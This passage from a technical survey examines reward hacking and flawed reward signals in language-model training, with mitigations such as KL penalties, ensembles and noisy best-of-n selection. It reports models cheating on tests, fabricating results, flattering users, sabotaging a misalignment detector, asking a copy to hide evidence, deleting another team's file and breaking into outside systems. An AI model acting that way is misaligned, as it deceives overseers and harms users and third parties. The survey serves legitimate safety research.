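The score is high if the policy strongly prefers a few tokens at each point, whether or not the answer is right.

The choice of formula affects how the policy exploits the reward. If the reward is the probability of the whole response, short answers have an advantage. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while a hundred such tokens have a joint probability of 0.00003. He et al. found that this reward produced overly brief answers. Rewarding low average entropy (little uncertainty per token) produced repetition, because a phrase is easy to predict once the policy has written it several times. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated more slowly.

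Self-certainty works for longer as a reward when it only weights the responses in a policy-gradient update. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* compared this method with adjusting the parameters to raise self-certainty directly, which improved accuracy at first and then led to collapse. The policy-gradient version remained stable. One likely reason is that GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, so a policy gains nothing from becoming equally more certain about every response.

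The scorer can be a frozen copy of the starting model or the current policy. According to Gupta and Joshi, a policy exploited a frozen self-certainty scorer near step 100, whereas a scorer that updated with the policy went 150 steps without being exploited. A policy can keep gaining reward from any text that a frozen scorer overrates. An updating scorer removes that fixed target, but the policy's own growing certainty then affects later rewards.

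The 150-step comparison was too short to be conclusive. Self-certainty eventually failed in He and colleagues' longer runs, which used a scorer that updated during training. It also failed on programming problems in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where sampling 8, 12 or 16 responses per prompt gave similarly poor results. A KL penalty slowed the decline but did not fully prevent it.

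### Why stabilisers can't correct a shared error

Taking more votes gives a better estimate of the policy's most common answer, which helps only if that answer is correct. If a policy gives the correct answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60 per cent, the correct answer wins the majority vote about 27 per cent of the time with nine votes and about 2 per cent of the time with 101.

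Other stabilisers keep the policy from converging too quickly. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) examines one of these, a bonus for rare answers. Adding a fixed-size bonus to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation prevents collapse, but adding it afterwards does not. The effect of the division probably explains the difference. If 63 of 64 responses agree, the division gives the remaining response an advantage of about −7.9, which outweighs a modest bonus added later. A bonus added before the division narrows the gap between the rewards themselves. But the bonus protects rare wrong answers as well as correct ones.

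*Co-rewarding* takes the majority answer to a rephrased question as the label for the original, and vice versa. Training with this method remained stable, while training with three rewards based on a single version of the question collapsed. The method should help when an error depends on the wording, but a misconception or the habit of answering "0" can persist after rephrasing. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such agreement usually delays exploitation without eliminating it.

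*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes further methods that give uncertain labels less weight or restrict updates to tokens where the policy is undecided. All of them still depend on the policy's own responses, so they have no basis for treating a wrong answer differently from a right one when the policy is equally consistent and confident in both. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that such safeguards reduce the bias but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

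A policy can judge its own answers more reliably when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy wrote solutions, then judged them under a separate prompt. Its judging accuracy dropped near step 200 but recovered to above 50 per cent, and the true reward kept rising. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, while the version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

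### A proof check on the majority answer

JURY-RL combines voting with Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs. The policy gives eight answers to a problem, and the system tries to prove that the most common one is correct. If it succeeds, the responses with that answer receive the reward. If it fails, a fallback reward penalises that answer and favours the more popular of the remaining ones. The system makes only one proof check for each problem's eight answers.

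The table compares average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general knowledge:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Self-certainty | 29.8 | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof check, no reward without a proof | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof check, majority rewarded without a proof | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
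| Proof check with the fallback | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

With the fallback, the proof check did about as well as the true answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that rewarding an unproven majority reinforces a false consensus, because it did worse than plain voting (fifth row). By their formula, however, the two methods assign identical rewards, because the majority answer is rewarded whether or not the proof succeeds. The gaps of 4.4 and 7.3 points in the two Qwen models therefore probably come from chance differences between runs or from implementation details. If chance can produce gaps that large, the smaller advantages in the table are uncertain too.

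The proof check also makes mistakes. Lean verifies a formal statement that a program has translated from the original problem, and the translation may be wrong. Of the answers the proof check accepted, 84.5 per cent were correct, compared with 75.9 per cent for a language-model judge. The proof check accepted 88.0 per cent of all correct answers, compared with 96.1 per cent for the judge.

The fallback can do harm when the majority is correct but the proof fails. Suppose six of eight responses are correct. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, each correct response gets an advantage of −0.58 and each wrong one gets 1.73. The size of the penalty makes no difference because the division rescales it.

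### Labels for some problems and a weak tool

Another option is to obtain true answers for some of the problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which labelling 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the labels, but not when they chose the problems at random. A label adds little where the majority answer is already right, as it was on about three quarters of MATH-500 questions in another study they cite. Most random labels go to such questions, and about four fifths of the wrong majority answers remain uncorrected.

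Even an unreliable check can help if it only changes how much each vote counts. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check responses before the vote. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25 to 39 per cent of the responses the tool approved were correct. Giving approved responses more weight still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

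An invented example shows how this is possible. Of 100 responses, 10 give the correct answer, 15 share a wrong one, and 75 give scattered wrong answers. The tool approves 60 per cent of correct responses and 20 per cent of wrong ones, or 6 and 18 responses, so only a quarter of its approvals are right. If an approved response counts as five votes and any other as one, the correct answer gets $4 + 6 \times 5 = 34$ votes and the shared wrong answer gets $12 + 3 \times 5 = 27$. The tool changes the result because it approves correct responses more often than wrong ones. It would not help if it shared the policy's error and approved the shared wrong answer as often as the correct one.

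Gupta and Joshi report that discarding every response the tool rejected made training worse. In the example, this would leave 24 of the 100 votes, and in a small group it might leave none for the correct answer.

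## Does this happen with human judges and in production models?

A language-model judge may accept an answer that a person would immediately reject. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of whether training also produces wrong answers that people accept. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's judgments and then trains a policy to score well on it.

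### A controlled test with human evaluators

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The policy, Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version with a task-specific reward model, fitted to human judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model, fitted to people's preferences between chatbot responses.

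The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. There were too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so the researchers based the reward on a pilot study, in which people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. They rewarded the policy, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This rule's correlation with human judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgments.

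The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 students with Python experience for the programs. The readers had the passage and three minutes, while the students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. For 250 questions per task, they assessed outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The researchers paid them more for correct verdicts.

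| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' true accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. The false positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong answers to the same questions. (The paper's abstract gives two of the increases as 24.1 and 18.3 per cent, but these are percentage points.)

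Lack of effort doesn't explain the mistakes. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds versus 540).

The starting policy often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by arguing for one option and then the other. The trained policy argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its programs were also harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full test set. The starting policy's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the student's first test.

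Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward, using the answer key and the full set of tests. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### Did the training setup make honesty impossible?

The strongest criticism concerns how the training code shortened its inputs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code cut each QuALITY passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, without any of the passage.

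The policy therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, so training could reward little except persuasive argument. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the policy chose the same letter for about 98 per cent of questions.

The human evaluators did have the passage, so the rise in their false positives is still a real measurement of those policies. The criticism is that competent training wouldn't normally produce such policies. This fits the earlier finding by Lyu and colleagues that policies exploit a judge on hard problems, where correct answers are scarce, because cutting the passages made nearly every question hard.

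Chandna and colleagues corrected the setup for the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the proxy reward rose.

In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but again shortened the passages for the policy and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall, so they classified the run as showing no reward hacking. But the proxy reward rose in this run too, and Wen and colleagues had warned about a rising proxy with flat accuracy. Only human evaluators could have shown whether the wrong answers had become more convincing, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

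They didn't retrain the programming policy either. For that policy, the code had truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would explain part of the loss of readability.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That reasonably describes many evaluators, but the paper didn't mention the missing text and presented the setup as standard practice. The experiment shows that training can produce answers that mislead careful people when the reward can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does so.

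### Later experiments with people

Later human studies mostly measure persuasion, without training a policy to satisfy the people it persuades. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a paid quiz while a persuader argued for a right or wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans with an incentive to succeed. It raised quiz-takers' accuracy when arguing for right answers and lowered it when arguing for wrong ones. Its influence weakened over repeated conversations, but the humans' did not.

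*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that when post-training made models more persuasive to people, it also tended to make their claims less accurate. The most persuasive strategy was to supply a lot of information, and it reduced accuracy substantially. Even so, 81 per cent of the models' claims across the experiments were rated more accurate than not.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) shows one likely mechanism. It trained a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for how far it shifted a reader's belief. Misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, increased substantially, because an honest argument and a dishonest one earned the same reward if they had the same effect. Three changes together reduced this behaviour and improved persuasion: instructions about acceptable strategies, a better starting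 model, and a reward that took the method of persuasion into account.

Human judges can also recover from mistakes if they hear both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), about half the judges began with a wrong belief, and debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. The result doesn't show how judges would cope with debaters trained to win their approval.

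### Thumbs-up feedback and the GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that training on users' feedback has had this effect in production. The best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

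OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a reward that combined several signals, such as whether responses were correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

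An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank response 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the users' ratings score the flattering one 0.6 higher. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the frank response's lead is

$$0.2(1-w) - 0.6w = 0.2 - 0.8w.$$

The frank response still leads by 0.04 at a weight of 20 per cent, but the flattering one leads by 0.04 at 30 per cent. Two changes that each reduce the frank response's lead can look harmless separately but reverse the ranking together. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

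OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before release. The offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These overlap with the signal that training had just begun to reward, so they were likely to share its bias, much as Liu and colleagues' gold judge shared the flaws of the judges it had trained.

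Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measured results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished the release on 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good, plan an optional early-testing phase, and give more weight to testers' impressions.

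The post-mortem documents a production model that users favoured in their ratings but its developer judged to be worse. It doesn't measure how much flattery increased or how much each change contributed, so it can't isolate the thumbs signal as the cause.

### Anthropic's production coding environments

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, reports an experiment on what else a model learns when training rewards cheating. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments where the cheating worked. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, these were real coding environments used in developing Claude.

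Supplying the information made the policy more likely to try a cheat and be rewarded for it, much as Lyu and colleagues planted patterns to make those patterns more likely to occur. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often Claude's normal training leads to cheating. Such cheating can also include interfering with the tests, which the opening section distinguished from fooling an estimator.

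After learning to cheat, the model misbehaved in ways that training had never rewarded, such as hiding its intentions and cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, according to the technology site The Decoder. This broader change in behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

Ordinary RLHF only partly corrected it. The model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming, so a chat-based test would have missed the problem. An inoculation prompt, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, worked better. Prompts that strictly forbade hacking made sabotage and lying more likely. A plausible explanation is that a model also learns to disobey when it hacks despite a ban, but not when it has permission.

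A follow-up, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), also found that misalignment rose at about the time runs began to hack and did not rise in runs that never learned to. With inoculation prompts, policies that hacked scored about as well on misalignment tests as those that had never hacked. The researchers also used synthetic documents to try to teach the model that hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model repeated this belief even under adversarial questioning, but the belief did not protect it from emergent misalignment.

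Inoculation leaves the flawed reward in place. When Khalifa and colleagues added a hint about the loophole to their training prompts, two Qwen models exploited the loophole in nearly 100 per cent of attempts. Removing the hint after training almost eliminated the behaviour. The models had learned to associate the exploit with the prompt, but training had still rewarded them for cheating instead of solving puzzles.

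The same dependence on the prompt may mean that some risk remains. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. A model that passes ordinary tests might then misbehave when a later prompt resembles its training.

### Cheating by frontier models in tests

Outside evaluators usually see only the finished model. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) could not get a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model that METR had tested with the same software for running agents.

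METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
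|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

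METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledged in its documentation that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

Rates of cheating vary widely between developers. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a tracker that includes a reward-hacking test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7.

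Gray Swan's broad definition covers both tampering with the scorer and overstepping a boundary to reach a goal. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. These rates therefore don't measure how often the models would fool an accuracy estimator with a wrong answer.

Cheating in a test, which doesn't update the model's parameters, also doesn't prove that training taught the model to cheat. Training may have rewarded similar shortcuts earlier, or the model may infer from the task that only the score matters. METR notes that its instructions and task wording can affect the cheating rate, which is consistent with the second explanation.

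Anthropic has more direct evidence for the first. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, relaying an October 2026 report in Fortune, describes an Anthropic experiment on tasks with known loopholes. After the model was repeatedly rewarded in training for using the loopholes, it was more likely to break rules in new simulations. In a cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the answers.

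The same report covers an analysis of a July 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent unable to solve a task received the same failing score whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this scoring was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

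The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose success scores 1, an honest failure scores 0, and a cheat that would otherwise succeed is caught with probability $d$. If being caught also scores 0, cheating on an impossible task earns $1-d$ on average, which beats honesty unless detection is certain. If being caught costs a penalty $c$, cheating pays only when

$$d < \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

To remove the advantage of cheating, the evaluator has to catch at least half of all cheats if the penalty is 1, and at least a tenth if the penalty is 9. This explains why a model trained under such scoring would learn to cheat. For a finished model, the scoring matters only if the model knows or guesses how it works.

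A penalty for detected cheating also rewards concealment. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour. But it warned that a sharp fall in visible cheating in later models could mean they had learned to avoid detection, and that pre-release tests can't rule this out.

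## Can the training algorithm tolerate a flawed estimator?

A developer who can't repair an estimator can still change how training uses its scores. The oldest defences limit how far the policy can move from its starting point. Newer ones discount scores that look unreliable, or rescale rewards to account for known error rates.

### What a KL penalty buys

The usual way to limit the policy's movement is to subtract a penalty from its reward. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, training maximises

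$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\tilde r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

A policy that fully optimises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\tilde r(y)/\beta}$. Two responses with the same score therefore keep their original ratio. On the hard prompt described earlier, 0.1 per cent of the starting policy's responses are correct, and the verifier also accepts the 1 per cent that are wrong but contain a trigger phrase. The formula gives these results:

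| Penalty strength | Correct | Wrong with the trigger phrase | Other wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.3% | 2.7% | 97.1% |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 5.7% | 56.6% | 37.7% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 9.1% | 90.5% | 0.4% |

A weaker penalty allows more learning and more exploitation in the same proportion. This is still better than training without a penalty, which eventually eliminated the correct answer on this prompt. On the easier prompt, where 20 per cent of responses were correct, the penalty does harm because it keeps the trigger responses at about 5 per cent of accepted responses, whereas training without a penalty had almost removed them.

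A KL penalty can also prevent longer training from recovering the accuracy lost to random errors. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the accuracy at which GRPO settles under this penalty. For a policy that starts at 20 per cent accuracy and trains with $\beta = 1$, the formula gives about 68 per cent with a perfect verifier, and about 45 per cent if the false positive and false negative rates are both 20 per cent.

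Early stopping limits the policy's movement by ending the run. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that a KL penalty had much the same effect, because it did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. Their fitted curve for reinforcement learning also suggests that it is better to stop too early than too late. Stopping at half the ideal distance keeps about 85 per cent of the possible gain, while going twice as far keeps about 61 per cent. But a developer needs a trusted measure of quality to find the ideal distance. Liu and colleagues' gold judge would not have helped, because its scores kept rising while the Llama policy learned to refuse every request.

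In the newer experiments described earlier, by Zhao, Liu, He and their colleagues, KL penalties usually delayed exploitation at best.

### When a small divergence can hide a useless policy

A KL penalty is reassuring only if a policy close to the starting one can't gain much from the estimator's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that such a policy sometimes can gain a lot. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error $X$, and call the error heavy-tailed if very large values are more common than under any exponential distribution. Formally, $e^{st}P(X > t)$ grows without limit as $t$ increases, for every positive $s$.

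Consider a policy that behaves like the starting one except that, with probability $10/t$, it gives a response with an error above $t$. These responses add at least about 10 to the average proxy reward, whatever the value of $t$. For large $t$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac{10}{t}\,\log\frac{10/t}{P(X > t)}.$$

The table compares a heavy-tailed error, with $P(X > t) = t^{-3}$, and a light-tailed one, with $P(X > t) = e^{-t}$:

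| Error $t$ | Share of responses affected | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.16 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0025 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the proxy reward stays high. In the last row, 99.999 per cent of the responses are exactly as good as they were before training. Replacing 10 with a larger number can make the proxy reward arbitrarily high. With the light tail, the same gain always requires changing the policy substantially.

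The proof requires scores with no practical upper limit, so it doesn't apply to a verifier that returns only 0 or 1. GRPO also limits the effect of extreme scores. In a group of eight, no response can have an advantage above 2.65, whether it beats the others by one point or by a million. Clipping the scores would also limit their effect, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can discard real information. Clipping a trading agent's rewards, for example, would hide the size of huge gains and losses.

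The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training may never find them. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, each response from the starting policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of an error above 1,000, so a run of a few million responses would probably never sample one.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two open models with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for the larger model, 16,000 responses written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They then searched for high-scoring text. A policy that used the highest-scoring text they found 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The gibberish attacks of 2026 produced much higher scores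 in newer reward models, but a fluent policy almost never writes such text, so moving towards it should still require a large KL divergence.

Light-tailed errors alone don't make a reward model safe, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward can grow without limit as the penalty weakens, but only if the error is also independent of the true reward. They also give an example without independence, in which true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The estimator's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and it scores all others perfectly. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet a response that scores above 6 is over a million times more likely to be a mediocre one with a large error than an excellent one. The average quality of the selected responses never rises more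 than one standard deviation above the starting average, however high the scores a developer selects for.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curves. If so, the practical danger comes less from rare, enormous errors than from ordinary errors that tend to occur in poor responses.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another defence is to train several reward models and be wary of responses on which they disagree. The models may differ only in their random seeds. Training can then reward a response with the average of their scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

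$$r_{\mathrm{ens}}(y) = \mathrm{mean}_k\, r_k(y) - \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}_k\, r_k(y).$$

An invented example with three reward models and $\gamma = 0.1$ shows how the rules differ:

| Response | Three scores | Average | Minimum | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploit that fools two models | 9, 8, 1 | 6 | 1 | 4.7 |
| Exploit that fools all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

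Averaging still favours the exploit that fools two models, while the other two rules favour the honest answer. None of the three rules helps when all three models make the same mistake.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the two cautious rules almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-$n$ sampling and reduced it in reinforcement learning. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues reported in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially if their members came from separate pretraining runs, but that policies still exploited them because the members shared some errors. Separately pretrained members have different random starting points but learn from the same preference data, so they can all learn the same false pattern.

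Studies of language-model judges have found the same problem, including the one in which nine leading models together were worth about two independent votes. Gupta and Joshi report that smarter ways of combining those votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to independent voting. In another study, a method that accounted for shared biases beat majority voting on most benchmarks and resisted two known attack phrases. Neither study trained a policy on the combined verdicts.

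### Penalising uncertainty with a single model

Keeping several large reward models loaded during training takes a lot of memory. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvPO, a method that estimates uncertainty from one reward model instead.

A typical reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding $e$, and multiplies it by a list of learned weights $\hat\phi$ to get the score $\hat\phi^\top e$. AdvPO treats the embedding as reliable and the weights as uncertain. It summarises the embeddings in the reward model's training data in the matrix $M = \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$ and assumes that the right weights $\phi$ lie in the confidence region

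$$(\phi - \hat\phi)^\top M\,(\phi - \hat\phi) \le B^2,$$

where $B$ sets the size of the region. The lowest score that any weights in this region give to a response is

$$\hat\phi^\top e - B\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}.$$

The square root is small for responses that resemble the training data and large for unfamiliar ones. Suppose the data contain 100 responses with the embedding $(1, 0)$ and four with $(0, 1)$. With $B = 1$, a new response with the embedding $(1, 0)$ loses 0.1 from its score, and one with $(0, 1)$ loses 0.5.

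Subtracting this amount from every response separately would be too pessimistic, because each response could have different worst-case weights. AdvPO looks for the one set of weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. In the same example, a policy that alternates between responses with embeddings $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ would lose 0.51 on each if they were penalised separately. But the policy's average embedding is $(1, 0)$, so changes to the second weight cancel out and the worst-case loss is only 0.1.

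Zhang and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimate on dialogue and summarisation, with a larger reward model as the gold judge. The estimated uncertainty generally rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened during training. An ensemble of three smaller reward models tracked the gap less well, especially in summarisation. They also report that, in a human-assisted evaluation, AdvPO produced better policies than standard training and earlier uncertainty penalties did.

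AdvPO's weakness is that it relies on the embedding. If the network represents an exploit almost exactly as it represents a good answer, the exploit will get a high score and a low uncertainty estimate.

A more recent method, from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), has a similar limitation. It reduces the weight of a reward when an ensemble disagrees about an action's value or when annotators disagree about its reward. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer reward-hacking incidents, but the tests used small grid worlds, simulated robots and simulated annotators. The method also assumes that large errors always come with high uncertainty. Language-model judges often break this assumption, as when Qwen2.5-72B accepted an empty opener about 90 per cent of the time.

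### Selecting from many responses

Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy unchanged, but it can exploit an estimator as thoroughly as training does. Suppose that 5 per cent of a policy's responses are correct, with a true reward of 0.9, and that the estimator scores them accurately. Another 0.1 per cent are worthless, but the estimator scores them 1. The rest are worthless and score 0. The estimator's mean squared error is only 0.001, yet the outcome depends heavily on $n$:

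| Responses sampled | Picks a correct one | Picks an overrated one | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 39.8% | 1.0% | 0.36 |
| 100 | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

A larger sample is more likely to contain a correct response, but also more likely to contain one so overrated that best-of-$n$ selects it instead. The regret of best-of-$n$ is how far its average true reward falls below that of a good comparison policy. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) cites a proof that this regret can grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the estimator's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses.

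Adding random noise to the scores before choosing the highest one limits this growth. With noise from a Gumbel distribution of scale $\sigma$, the chance of choosing a response is proportional to $e^{\tilde r(y)/\sigma}$. For very large $n$, the chosen response has the same distribution as under the best policy with a KL penalty of strength $\sigma$. In the example, a scale of 0.1 keeps overrated responses to 5 per cent of choices and gives an average true reward of 0.85, however many more candidates are added. A scale of 0.02 is too small, because overrated responses are then chosen 75 per cent of the time and the average falls to 0.23.

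A more cautious rule accepts candidates with a probability proportional to

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\tilde r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ makes the average weight equal to 1. This comes from replacing the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, which charges more for making a rare response very common. The weight rises in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially, so a slightly higher score brings only a slightly higher weight. With $\beta = 0.04$, an overrated response in the example gets a weight of 22.1 and a correct one 19.6. The rule returns an overrated response only 2.2 per cent of the time, and the average true reward is 0.88.

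No selection rule that uses only the candidates, their probabilities and their scores can remove the problem entirely. For any such rule, some combination of true reward and estimator produces a regret of at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. The coverage $C$ is larger when the starting policy rarely produces the responses that the comparison policy favours. In the example, a comparison policy that always gives one of the correct responses has a coverage of 20, so the bound is about 0.035. The chi-squared rule can match this bound up to a constant factor if the developer chooses $\beta$ well.

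Jain and colleagues added noise mainly to protect the people whose preferences trained the reward model, and found that the noise also limited reward hacking. They tested noisy versions of both rules with two language models and four reward models on mathematics and general knowledge. Ordinary best-of-$n$ got worse beyond a certain number of candidates, while the noisy methods did not.

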